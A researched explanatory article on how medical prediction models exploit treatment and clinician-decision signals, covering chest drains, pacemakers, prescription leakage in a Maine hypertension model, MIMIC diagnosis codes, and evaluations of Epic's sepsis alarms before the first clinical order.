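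The numbers resemble those for drains, but the network was making a different kind of prediction. A film with a metal plate is abnormal under MURA's labels, so a network that flags the plate is correct. However, the 0.91 doesn't measure how well the network finds untreated injuries.

In MURA, the hardware inflates the overall AUROC only slightly. If it appears in 11% of abnormal cases, and every group is compared with the same normal films, the AUROC for the other 89% is (0.91 − 0.11 × 0.98) / 0.89, or about 0.90. The low score for joint disease is due more to subtle signs and poor labels, since only 60% of those films were labeled "abnormal". Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think the MURA results are unlikely to matter clinically, because degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

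### When treatment hides the disease

Treatment can also remove the signs that a model needs. *Influence of Pacemaker Artifacts on Deep Neural Networks for ECG Classification* (Graf, Hempel and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The researchers tested how well a network trained on 2.3 million Brazilian ECGs detected atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. They used four groups of 541 US recordings, two from patients with atrial fibrillation and two from patients without it. In each pair, one group had pacemakers and the other did not.

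| | No pacemaker | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.850 | 0.770 |
| Sensitivity | 0.630 | 0.423 |
| Specificity | 0.950 | 0.957 |
| Missed cases, out of 541 | 200 | 312 |

The network missed more cases of atrial fibrillation in paced patients, but its specificity hardly changed. If it had treated the pacemaker as a sign of atrial fibrillation, it would have raised more false alarms in these patients, so the results give no sign of that shortcut. Atrial fibrillation normally shows up as an irregular beat and a missing P wave, the small wave produced by the upper chambers of the heart. A pacemaker can impose a regular beat and alter the activity of those chambers, which leaves the network with fewer signs to detect.

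The patients at risk are therefore those with pacemakers, whereas pneumothorax models did worst on untreated patients. This failure matters because paced patients have an estimated 30% to 50% lifetime risk of atrial fibrillation.

The pacemaker may not account for the whole gap. Graf, Hempel and colleagues suggest that the Brazilian training data contained fewer paced patients, in which case the network may have had too few of their recordings to learn from. They also identified pacemakers and atrial fibrillation from diagnosis codes, which don't guarantee that the device was pacing or that the abnormal rhythm was present during a particular recording.

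### Scars and drug effects

Some treatments leave traces in the body but no device. In diabetic retinopathy, diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors treat severe cases with a laser, which leaves scars visible in photographs of the eye. *The SUSTech-SYSU dataset for automated exudate detection and diabetic retinopathy grading* explains that these scars usually indicate severe retinopathy, but that some of the lesions used for grading may disappear after treatment. The dataset therefore has a separate category for photographs with laser marks.

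A model can detect retinopathy without mistaking laser scars for it. In *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy (SMART)*, an automated screening tool did not flag laser marks as retinopathy in treated eyes without active disease. Other studies exclude people who have had laser treatment, so they can't show whether their models behave the same way or harm these patients. Whether a model should ignore the scars depends on its task. *Segmentation of Laser Marks of Diabetic Retinopathy in the Fundus Photographs* notes that British screening uses them to help distinguish stable, treated disease from active disease.

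Drugs leave subtler traces. *Deep learning and feature based medication classifications from EEG* tested whether a model could tell from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, whether a patient was taking the epilepsy drugs Dilantin or Keppra, or neither. The results were clearest for abnormal recordings. Patients who take no epilepsy drug may also have a different illness, so a model that separates them from treated patients could be detecting the difference in illness rather than the drug.

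The effects of epilepsy and its medication are hard to separate because most patients take medication. *Resting state EEG in young children with Tuberous Sclerosis Complex*, a study of a genetic disease that often causes seizures, links stronger fast "beta" waves both to some medications and to frequent seizures. In *Abnormal local markers of sleep homeostasis in patients with focal epilepsy*, every patient was taking anti-seizure drugs. The paper argues that the drugs are unlikely to fully explain the stronger brain waves it reports, because the patients took many different ones, but it had no drug-free recordings for comparison.

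Testing untreated patients gives more direct evidence, and two such tests had different results. *Limited clinical validity of univariate resting-state EEG markers for classifying seizure disorders* examined 148 people who had never taken the medication. Two EEG measures that had looked promising in earlier research distinguished epilepsy from non-epileptic seizures with 48% accuracy, no better than chance. Drug effects could have made the measures look useful earlier, but so could small samples or differences between the groups, and the study did not compare these explanations.

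*Pattern Classification of Large-Scale Functional Brain Networks* reports the opposite result for brain scans. The researchers trained a classifier on medicated epilepsy patients and healthy people, then tested it on 18 unmedicated patients. It recognised 15 of them (83.3%), and the researchers concluded that it was mainly detecting epilepsy, not the drugs.

That is useful evidence against a pure drug shortcut, since a classifier that recognised only drugs should have labelled most of these patients healthy. But the sample is small, and a 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 18 is about 59% to 96%. All 18 patients had epilepsy, so the test measured only sensitivity.

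Medication could also mislead models that use psychiatric brain scans. *Pattern of neural responses to verbal fluency shows diagnostic specificity* used brain activity to distinguish people with schizophrenia, people with bipolar disorder and healthy people. It found no significant effect of antipsychotic dose, but cautions that medication could still make the groups easier to separate. It recommends repeating the study in unmedicated patients, because a diagnostic tool would be most useful before treatment starts.

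### Monitoring equipment and marks of investigation

Many objects in medical images show that a patient is receiving care but not that a condition has been treated. The wires of an ECG monitor show that staff are watching a patient, who may have any of many conditions. Ink or a ruler beside a mole shows that a doctor thought it worth examining. A skin-cancer model that relies on the ink is using the doctor's suspicion, so it may fail on a mole that nobody has yet found suspicious.

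Networks can learn these marks as readily as they learn devices. Weng and colleagues repeated their experiment using rulers in photographs of skin lesions. A network trained on photographs in which every malignant lesion came with a ruler had an AUROC of 0.98 on similar photographs and 0.70 on balanced ones. A network trained on balanced photographs had an AUROC of 0.85 on the balanced ones.

Some marks are associated with normal or benign findings. According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, colourful plasters tend to appear near benign lesions in a widely used collection of skin images, and insertion tubes appear mostly in the normal images of a digestive tract collection. A model that relied on either mark could miss disease when the mark is present.

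Public labels often mix these categories. CheXpert has a single label, "support devices", for pacemakers, wires and tubes. If a model's results differ between X-rays with and without that label, the difference could come from treatment, from monitoring or from how ill the patients were. Anyone looking for a treatment artifact therefore has to label the individual devices first.

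## What happens when medication and procedure records reveal the diagnosis?

Electronic health records list treatments as prescriptions, procedure codes and orders. These are easier for a model to use than a device in an image, because each drug or procedure usually has its own column in the data. For example, a prescription for a blood-pressure drug is strong evidence that a doctor has found high blood pressure (hypertension), even if nobody has recorded the diagnosis.

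### The hypertension model

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, wanted to identify people at high risk of hypertension early enough to prevent it. They used records from a network that covered almost 95% of the population of Maine. They trained the model on the 2013 records of 823,627 people, 92,512 of whom received their first recorded diagnosis in 2014. They tested it on the 2014 records of 680,810 people, 60,065 of whom received a diagnosis in 2015.

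The final model used 169 variables, 98 of which were prescriptions. Its AUROC was 0.917 on the training group and 0.870 on the test group, while earlier hypertension models had scored between 0.71 and 0.81. In the test group, 51% of the people in the highest risk category received a diagnosis within the year, compared with 1.2% in the lowest. The model was already in use in Maine when the paper appeared.

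Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, examined the predictor ranking in the original paper's appendix. Five of the top six predictors were the common blood-pressure drugs lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan. The original paper's main text had emphasised age, chronic diseases, mental illness and social conditions.

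Ye and colleagues excluded people with an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, but not people already taking drugs for it. Suppose a woman has taken lisinopril for years, but no clinic in the network has entered the code for hypertension, so she counts as free of the disease. The next year, a doctor enters the code at a routine visit, and she becomes a "new" case. A model that uses lisinopril as a predictor would predict this correctly, but it would only have identified an old case that was missing from the records.

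The data began in January 2013, so the check for earlier diagnoses covered only one year for the training group and two for the test group, which makes such cases more likely. Ye and colleagues acknowledged that some people with hypertension might have no recorded diagnosis, but discussed this only as a reason the study might underestimate how common the disease is.

A model that relies on prescriptions to predict hypertension finds the wrong patients for prevention. It picks out people who already take lisinopril for hypertension and are past the stage it was meant to predict. It will tend to score people too low when their blood pressure is rising unnoticed, because they have no such prescription.

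### How many "new" cases were old?

Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues raised this possibility and asked for a new AUROC with the problem corrected. The journal invited the original paper's corresponding author to reply but received no response. Without the corrected figure, nobody can say how much the drugs contributed to the original AUROC of 0.870.

Data from Slovenia show that treatment often appears in the records before the diagnosis. In *Inferring Chronic Treatment Onset from ePrescription Data*, Poličar, Stanimirović and Zupan (2026) studied 2.4 million people there. Electronic prescribing covered almost the whole country soon after its introduction in 2016, but diagnosis recording grew more slowly, from 350,000 entries in 2016 to over 10 million by 2020.

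The team estimated when long-term treatment began from the gaps between a patient's prescriptions for the same drug. These gaps are irregular when a drug is prescribed occasionally but become regular during long-term treatment, typically about 100 days, or nearly a year for renewable prescriptions. For each patient and drug, the method finds the date when a change from irregular to regular prescribing best explains the gaps. It requires at least six prescriptions, so one stray prescription cannot count as the start of a disease.

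Across diseases, the estimated start of treatment often came before the recorded diagnosis. A simpler rule, which used the first prescription marked "chronic", gave even earlier dates, but some were impossible, including a substantial number of COVID-19 cases dated as early as 2016. The Slovenian results support the critics' explanation, but they can't show how common the problem was in Maine, where diagnosis recording may have been more complete.

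The timing of the diagnoses in Maine also fits the explanation. In the highest risk category, 21.3% of people received a diagnosis within three months and 50.9% within the year. If the risk had stayed constant all year, about 16% would have received one in the first three months. Diagnoses would come early if some patients were only waiting for someone to enter a code. However, this is weak evidence, because people with several illnesses see doctors often and may get any new diagnosis sooner.

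The drugs may explain only part of the score. Doctors prescribe some of them for other conditions, such as lisinopril for heart failure, and a quarter of the people in the highest risk category had cardiovascular disease. Some of these patients may have developed hypertension later, as the model predicted.

Age probably mattered a lot too. In the test group, 59% were under 35, and they made up 89% of the lowest risk category. Among people aged 65 or over, the AUROC was only 0.744. It should have been much higher if prescriptions had revealed most of the cases in that age group.

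Other hypertension models have lower scores, but they aren't directly comparable. The model in *Predicting new cases of hypertension in Swedish primary care* used only diagnosis codes and had an AUROC of about 0.75. The study compared patients with controls of the same age and sex, so age could not improve the model's predictions, and it excluded people with cardiovascular disease or diabetes.

*Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* reports an AUROC of 0.771 for predictions over ten years. The study defined a new case as a man whose pharmacy records showed that he had started a blood-pressure drug. This definition includes treated men whose diagnosis nobody recorded, but it misses men with untreated hypertension.

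### The ventilator test

Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues illustrated the danger with a different task, predicting which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care. They trained one model with mechanical ventilation among its predictors and one without. Removing ventilation lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and precision (positive predictive value) from 0.49 to 0.17.

Patients usually go on a ventilator only after they reach intensive care. A hospital predicting who will need an intensive care bed would not yet have that information, so the lower scores are the relevant ones. The fall in AUROC is easier to interpret than the fall in precision, because precision also depends on the cut-off for flagging a patient, which the letter doesn't give.

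The test shows that one treatment variable can account for much of a model's apparent performance, but the drop could be larger or smaller for the hypertension model. Ventilation is an example of temporal leakage, whereas the blood-pressure prescriptions already existed when the model would be used, so checking dates would not have removed them. An antibiotic order can cause the same problem in a sepsis model.

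The hypertension study also had flawed labels because it treated the first recorded code as the start of the disease. Removing the drugs from the predictors would not correct this. Patients with old, uncoded hypertension would still count as new cases, and the model could identify them from other signs, such as frequent clinic visits.

### Which information may a model use?

Both examples count as leakage under a broad definition that predates the dispute. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". The paper drew on industry projects and controversies over public prediction competitions. Its definition doesn't specify what counts as legitimate, which depends on what the model is for.

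Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, use the hypertension study as their example of a model with illegitimate features. They argue that the model would not have the drug information for a new patient, and that predicting hypertension is trivial if doctors already know the patient takes the drugs. They don't divide this category further, because judging whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the subject. Instead, they ask researchers to justify each feature they use.

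Another of their categories covers test data that do not represent the cases a claim is about. Pneumothorax test sets in which most cases already have a chest drain fit this category well. Their term "temporal leakage" also has a narrower sense, which is testing a forecasting model on data older than its training data.

Their survey found 20 papers that documented errors in 329 studies across 17 fields. They consider this a lower bound, partly because most of the 20 papers checked only the text of each study and not its code or data. But the total covers every kind of leakage, including simple mistakes such as having no separate test set, so it doesn't show how often models exploit treatment records.

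Measurements that define a disease can create the same circularity as drug records. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), a systematic review, found studies that predicted kidney disease from creatinine and albumin, which doctors also use to diagnose it. The review calls this "direct leakage" and uses "proxy leakage" for features that only correlate with the diagnostic criteria. Adding proxies raised one model's accuracy by 5%. The review notes that the two kinds of leakage together can produce nearly perfect scores even when every measurement predates the diagnosis.

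*CardioMeta* (2026) compares models for diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease with and without current diagnostic information. All of them performed substantially better with that information. The paper interprets the higher scores as measuring how well a model can identify disease that doctors have already documented. It recommends that studies report whether medication indicators, diagnostic thresholds or disease history are used in both the label and the input.

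### Codes that hospitals finalise after discharge

Diagnosis codes can reveal what happened during a hospital stay, including the treatment. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* tested how much these codes reveal about deaths in hospital. The researchers used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, with 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients. Patients died in 8,417 of these admissions (2.0%).

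The team trained three standard models on the diagnosis codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory results or medication. They split the admissions by date and tested the models on the most recent ones.

| Model | AUROC for death in hospital (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.976 (0.973–0.980) |
| Random forest | 0.971 (0.967–0.974) |
| XGBoost | 0.973 (0.968–0.977) |

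These scores were higher than those of published models that had also used many other parts of the record. They were higher because some codes were closely tied to death. In the logistic regression, the largest odds ratios were 220 for cardiac arrest, 113 for brain death and 98 for an encounter for palliative care. An odds ratio is the factor by which a code multiplies the odds of death when the other codes stay the same. As a rough illustration, multiplying the average odds in this database by 98 raises the probability of death from 2% to about 67%.

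The codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders record decisions about treatment. The do-not-resuscitate code was the most important feature in the XGBoost model. A model that received these orders when doctors entered them would avoid temporal leakage, but it would still depend on the doctors' judgement that the patient might die.

Another important code in the XGBoost model, ranked 17th, was superficial injury to the cornea. The researchers suggest that clinicians may document such minor injuries when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code could indicate a low risk of death. This is a guess, but it shows how a code might be informative because of what clinicians chose to write down.

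The team also reviewed 100 published prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III. Of these, 92 predicted an event during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that admission as inputs. According to the documentation of both databases, these codes are produced after discharge.

The review selected studies by citations per year, so the 40.2% figure describes prominent papers, not a random sample. The review also didn't measure how much the codes inflated each result. Some codes describe long-standing conditions such as diabetes, which doctors would have known about from the start, so removing all the codes would discard some legitimate information.

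Even the flag that marks a condition as "present on admission" doesn't solve the problem, because hospitals add it after they assign the codes. A model used during the stay would not have it.

### The same information in words

Clinical notes can reveal a decision before it appears as a code or an order. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, studied 1,956 admissions for planned spine surgery. The task was to predict which patients would go home the next day, and 438 did. Notes from the day of surgery often contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow", so a model could predict the discharge by repeating the clinicians' plan.

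In an earlier paper, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), the team trained BioClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, and measured how much each word contributed to its predictions. Words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" were among the most influential. The team then masked the most influential words that also appeared on a list of discharge terms and trained the model again.

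| | Original notes | Masked notes |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The masked version gave somewhat better probabilities but missed more of the patients who went home. The small fall in AUROC suggests that the model could rank patients fairly well without the masked words, but the remaining text may still have contained clues.

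Masking can leave most of a clue in place. In one example from the later paper, it hides only "tomorrow" in the note "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", so a model can still learn from "likely home". Cho and colleagues acknowledge that models may infer hidden words from context and that some of this language is legitimate planning. A hospital that wants the prediction on the evening after surgery already has the surgeon's plan, so a model that repeats it adds little.

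The way the team selected notes may have left another clue. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the team kept only notes from the day of surgery. For longer stays, it removed notes from the day before discharge onwards. A patient who stayed five days could therefore have notes from the third day after surgery, which no next-day patient could have. A mention of that third day would reveal the longer stay, even with discharge terms masked.

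In another experiment, the team combined masked notes with other hospital data. Three of the four models then predicted that nobody would go home the next day, although their AUROCs were still 0.89 to 0.91. This suggests that removing clues can make a model useless at its usual cut-off even when it still ranks patients well. But a model that always predicts a longer stay should be right for about 78% of the patients the paper describes, and the paper reports 96%. The masked and unmasked results may therefore come from different groups.

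Language models that diagnose patients from written cases have a similar problem. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of decisions by clinical AI, distinguishes between a model claiming to know a test result before its release and one basing a decision on evidence from later in the record. The case description can also contain hindsight, because researchers often build it from a discharge summary, which a doctor wrote after learning the diagnosis.

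In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured how much easier this makes the task. They gave four language models three descriptions of each of 1,053 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV and asked them to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. One description contained what was known on arrival, such as the main complaint, vital signs and past illnesses. The other two were a summary of the kind used in AI benchmarks and the history section of the discharge summary.

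| Text given to the models | Average accuracy | Accuracy without diagnosis names |
|---|---|---|
| Information from arrival | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered every score but barely changed the gaps between them. The team then repeated the original comparison on 1,091 other patients, using a success criterion set in advance. Accuracy was 11.1 percentage points higher with the summary than with the information from arrival, and 18.1 points higher with the discharge history.

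Writing style explains little of the difference, since accuracy rose by only 1.5 points when the team rewrote the arrival information as a narrative. But the gaps are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because some of the extra information in the later texts would have been available at the bedside. MIMIC-IV contains no notes that emergency doctors wrote at the time, so the arrival description lacks the patient's account of the current illness.

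Treatment seems to account for little of the gap in these common emergencies. Although 42% to 47% of the discharge histories listed a procedure, deleting treatment words from the benchmark-style summaries changed a simple text classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The classifier's most useful words included symptoms such as "melena" (black stools caused by bleeding in the gut). Treatment may matter more in rare diseases. Zhu and colleagues cite an audit that found language models inferring the diagnosis from treatments mentioned in the case description.

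## Do sepsis alarms predict sepsis or the clinician's response to it?

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), about one in three patients who die in hospital has it. No single test confirms sepsis, so doctors have to act on suspicion. They order blood cultures to look for bacteria, measure lactate (a substance that can build up when tissues lack oxygen), and give antibiotics and fluids. Each step leaves an entry in the health record that a sepsis model can use as a clue.

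Hospitals want automatic alarms because late treatment is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. Ordinary records can give the opposite impression. *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment* reports on 1,559 patients in Norway. Of those who received antibiotics within an hour, 13.6% died within 30 days, compared with 5.9% of those who received them after two to three hours, probably because doctors treated the sickest patients first.

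### How clinicians' decisions entered Epic's first model

Much of the evidence on this question concerns the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have adopted. Its developer, Epic Systems, sells health record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use. The first version of the model is a logistic regression that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

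Clinicians' decisions affected both the inputs and the label of Epic's sepsis model. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, list medications and procedures among the inputs, alongside vital signs, laboratory results and existing illnesses. Epic labelled cases as sepsis if hospitals had billed for it. It dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the model there, objected that Epic had trained it to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Because hospitals are unlikely to bill for sepsis that clinicians miss, the label probably left out those cases.

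A model that uses test results can also repeat a doctor's oversight. Suppose an elderly woman with sepsis arrives confused after a fall. Her doctor suspects a stroke, so nobody measures her lactate or takes a blood culture. If the model treats missing results as normal, it gives her a low score. An alarm that works this way is least useful for patients whose sepsis the doctor has overlooked.

Early evaluations found that the alarm often came late. Bennett and colleagues studied 8,206 hospitalisations at five Colorado hospitals in 2017. The model's AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. But its score reached the alert threshold a median of 7 hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test. The model did not run in the emergency departments, which may explain part of the delay. In a later evaluation reported by EHRIntelligence, clinicians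 first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher thresholds.

In the best-known evaluation, published in 2021, Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. They defined sepsis by criteria based on those of the CDC and Medicare, not by billing codes alone. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations, including 843 with sepsis, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

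According to TechTarget, an Epic spokesperson replied that clinicians recognise many septic patients themselves and that the model is meant to find the harder cases early. The Michigan team had counted such cases and found that only 183 of the 843 septic patients the model flagged had not received timely antibiotics. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* explains "timely" as before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. These 183 patients made up 7% of all sepsis cases and fewer than 3% of all the patients it flagged, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of them. Even this may overstate the benefit, because a doctor might already have suspected sepsis in some of the 183.

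### Predictions before the first order

The 2021 evaluation didn't separate predictions made before doctors acted from those made afterwards. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) made this distinction at the same hospital, using 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%).

The team used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a proxy for clinicians recognising sepsis. In 84.8% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The lactate test was most often ordered first.

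The team gave each patient the highest score the model had produced before a cut-off time, because a hospital's alert goes off as soon as the score crosses the threshold. They then moved the cut-off earlier:

| Scores counted for septic patients | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
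| Before sepsis criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 5% in the last row is about the same as the prevalence of sepsis, so these alerts were no better than picking patients at random.

The AUROC also varied with the type of order. It was 0.61 for predictions made before the first fluids order and 0.53 for those made before the first blood culture, which doctors may order when they strongly suspect sepsis. It was 0.49 before any diagnostic order and 0.55 before any treatment order. Kamran and colleagues think this suggests that the model benefited from the clinical intuition behind the tests. They add that the tests usually came earlier than the treatments, which made prediction harder.

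### How much of the fall was due to the orders?

The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 does not measure how much clinicians' decisions contributed to the score. Yang and colleagues point out that cutting off predictions at a proxy for clinical recognition changes the mix of patients and predictions in the test, and can change the prevalence of the outcome. A model's score could therefore fall even if the model did not use clinicians' decisions.

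In the Michigan test, the sensitivities and positive predictive values in all three rows fit the same number of false alarms, about 15,500. This suggests that the cut-off shortened only the septic patients' records, and that patients without sepsis kept all their scores until discharge.

That matters because the team used each patient's highest score, and a longer record gives more chances of a high one. Imagine a useless model that produces random scores. If a septic patient has *n* scores and another patient has *m*, the septic patient has the higher maximum with probability

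*n* / (*n* + *m*)

Septic patients met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, and patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. With these durations, the useless model would have an AUROC of 5 / 91, or about 0.05. Septic patients stayed for a median of 268 hours, so if every score until discharge counted, the same model would have an AUROC of about 0.76.

Real scores change slowly from one prediction to the next, so the actual distortion must be much smaller. But it would still have raised the 0.87 and lowered the 0.62 and the 0.47. The model may therefore have had some ability to detect sepsis early, despite the 0.47.

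An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information. Septic patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. When Kamran and colleagues divided patients into five groups by number of orders, the model did worse before the first sign of treatment in every group, but the gap was smaller in the groups with more orders.

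They also built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and information from past visits, but no orders. With the same cut-off, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. The difference of 0.06 estimates the effect of the orders better than the full 0.15 does, but it is still rough, because the comparison model had little room to fall before reaching chance and nurses may measure vital signs more often when they are worried about a patient.

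Whatever caused the fall, the alerts would have been of little use to the hospital, because the model flagged 20% of septic patients before the first order and about 21% of patients without sepsis at some point in their stay.

### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* described company documents in which Epic recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use. The documents also showed that Epic was adopting a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and was making the model rely less on antibiotic orders. The new version uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It still uses treatment data. Dutta and colleagues list medication administration and procedures among its inputs.

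Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Their recognition proxy was the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. These are the results for the new version:

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria were met | AUROC before the first order | Median warning before the first order |
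|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The warning times cover only the septic patients whom the model caught, at a threshold that caught 60% of them.

The small drops are encouraging, but the two cut-offs may often have been close together. At Michigan, the median warning was 7.3 hours before the sepsis criteria and 7.1 hours before the first order. If a patient had no order before meeting the criteria, the two cut-offs were the same.

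The old version's results suggest that the test could still detect dependence on orders. On the same patients, the old version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 before the sepsis criteria were met, but Wong and colleagues report that it did not maintain moderate performance before the first order. The new version did maintain it, which is good evidence that it depends less on what clinicians have already ordered.

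Epic made its changes together and none of these studies tested them separately, so it is unknown which one made the difference. Less reliance on antibiotic orders would produce a smaller drop. Training on local data may also help, but the new version can score well without it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested it without local training on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area and found an AUROC of 0.86.

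Part of the apparent improvement since the Michigan study comes from testing on different patients. Kamran and colleagues studied only people admitted to hospital, whereas Wong and colleagues included everyone evaluated in the emergency department. Many of those people go home within hours and are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested the new version on a similar mix, in which 68% of patients went home from the emergency department. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among those admitted. The new version still outperforms the old one on the same patients, but by less than the difference between 0.62 and 0.92 suggests.

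Staff in the four health systems saw the new version's alerts, which could have inflated the results. An alert may prompt a doctor to take a culture and give antibiotics, both of which count towards the definition of sepsis, so a patient could meet the definition partly because of the alert. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, but the old version had already been producing alerts. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model without showing staff its alerts, and their result of 0.89 falls within the range from the four systems.

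When Wong and colleagues tested the new version, they followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no result from a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. This excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a result. They made up 9.8% to 30.1% of septic visits, depending on the health system, and the published results don't measure how well the model would work for them.

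### One score per patient or one per prediction?

The AUROC of 0.86 that Tuttle and colleagues found also depends on how they counted predictions. They first gave each patient a single score, as the other teams did. When they instead judged each hour's prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24.

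The single score favoured the model because half of the stays without sepsis lasted less than 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. In the Michigan data, patients without sepsis stayed much longer, so using the highest score probably lowered the model's measured performance there.

Other teams found better results for individual predictions. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.84 over eight hours in their silent test, and the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve hours in the four health systems. Both teams used locally trained versions. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission, so the higher rate of sepsis early in a stay did not raise the model's score.

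Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm can suppress a later alert that would have been useful.

### A label that includes the treatment

Epic's new definition of sepsis onset still depends on clinicians' decisions. The updated model uses Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Researchers treat a culture together with antibiotics as evidence that clinicians suspected an infection. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, this excludes any patient with sepsis who never received treatment. If the model flagged such a patient, the evaluation would count the alert as a false alarm.

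Dutta and colleagues measured how much the definition matters. They ran the new version on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in 2024 and scored the same predictions against three definitions:

| Definition | Main use | What sets the time of onset | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | Culture or antibiotics | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 0.94 |
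| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 0.85 |

For each definition, the team used the earliest qualifying time as the onset. They then repeated the test using only predictions made before doctors ordered cultures or antibiotics. The AUROC fell slightly for SEP-1 but did not fall for the other two definitions.

This result is close to automatic for Sepsis-3. The onset time was already that of the first culture or antibiotic order, so the test had few later predictions to remove and can't show whether the model depends on these orders. SEP-1 provides a better test because its onset doesn't depend on treatment.

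The lactate test provides another check because it isn't part of the Sepsis-3 definition. When Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Yet they say in their discussion that performance did not fall significantly before clinical recognition under any of the definitions.

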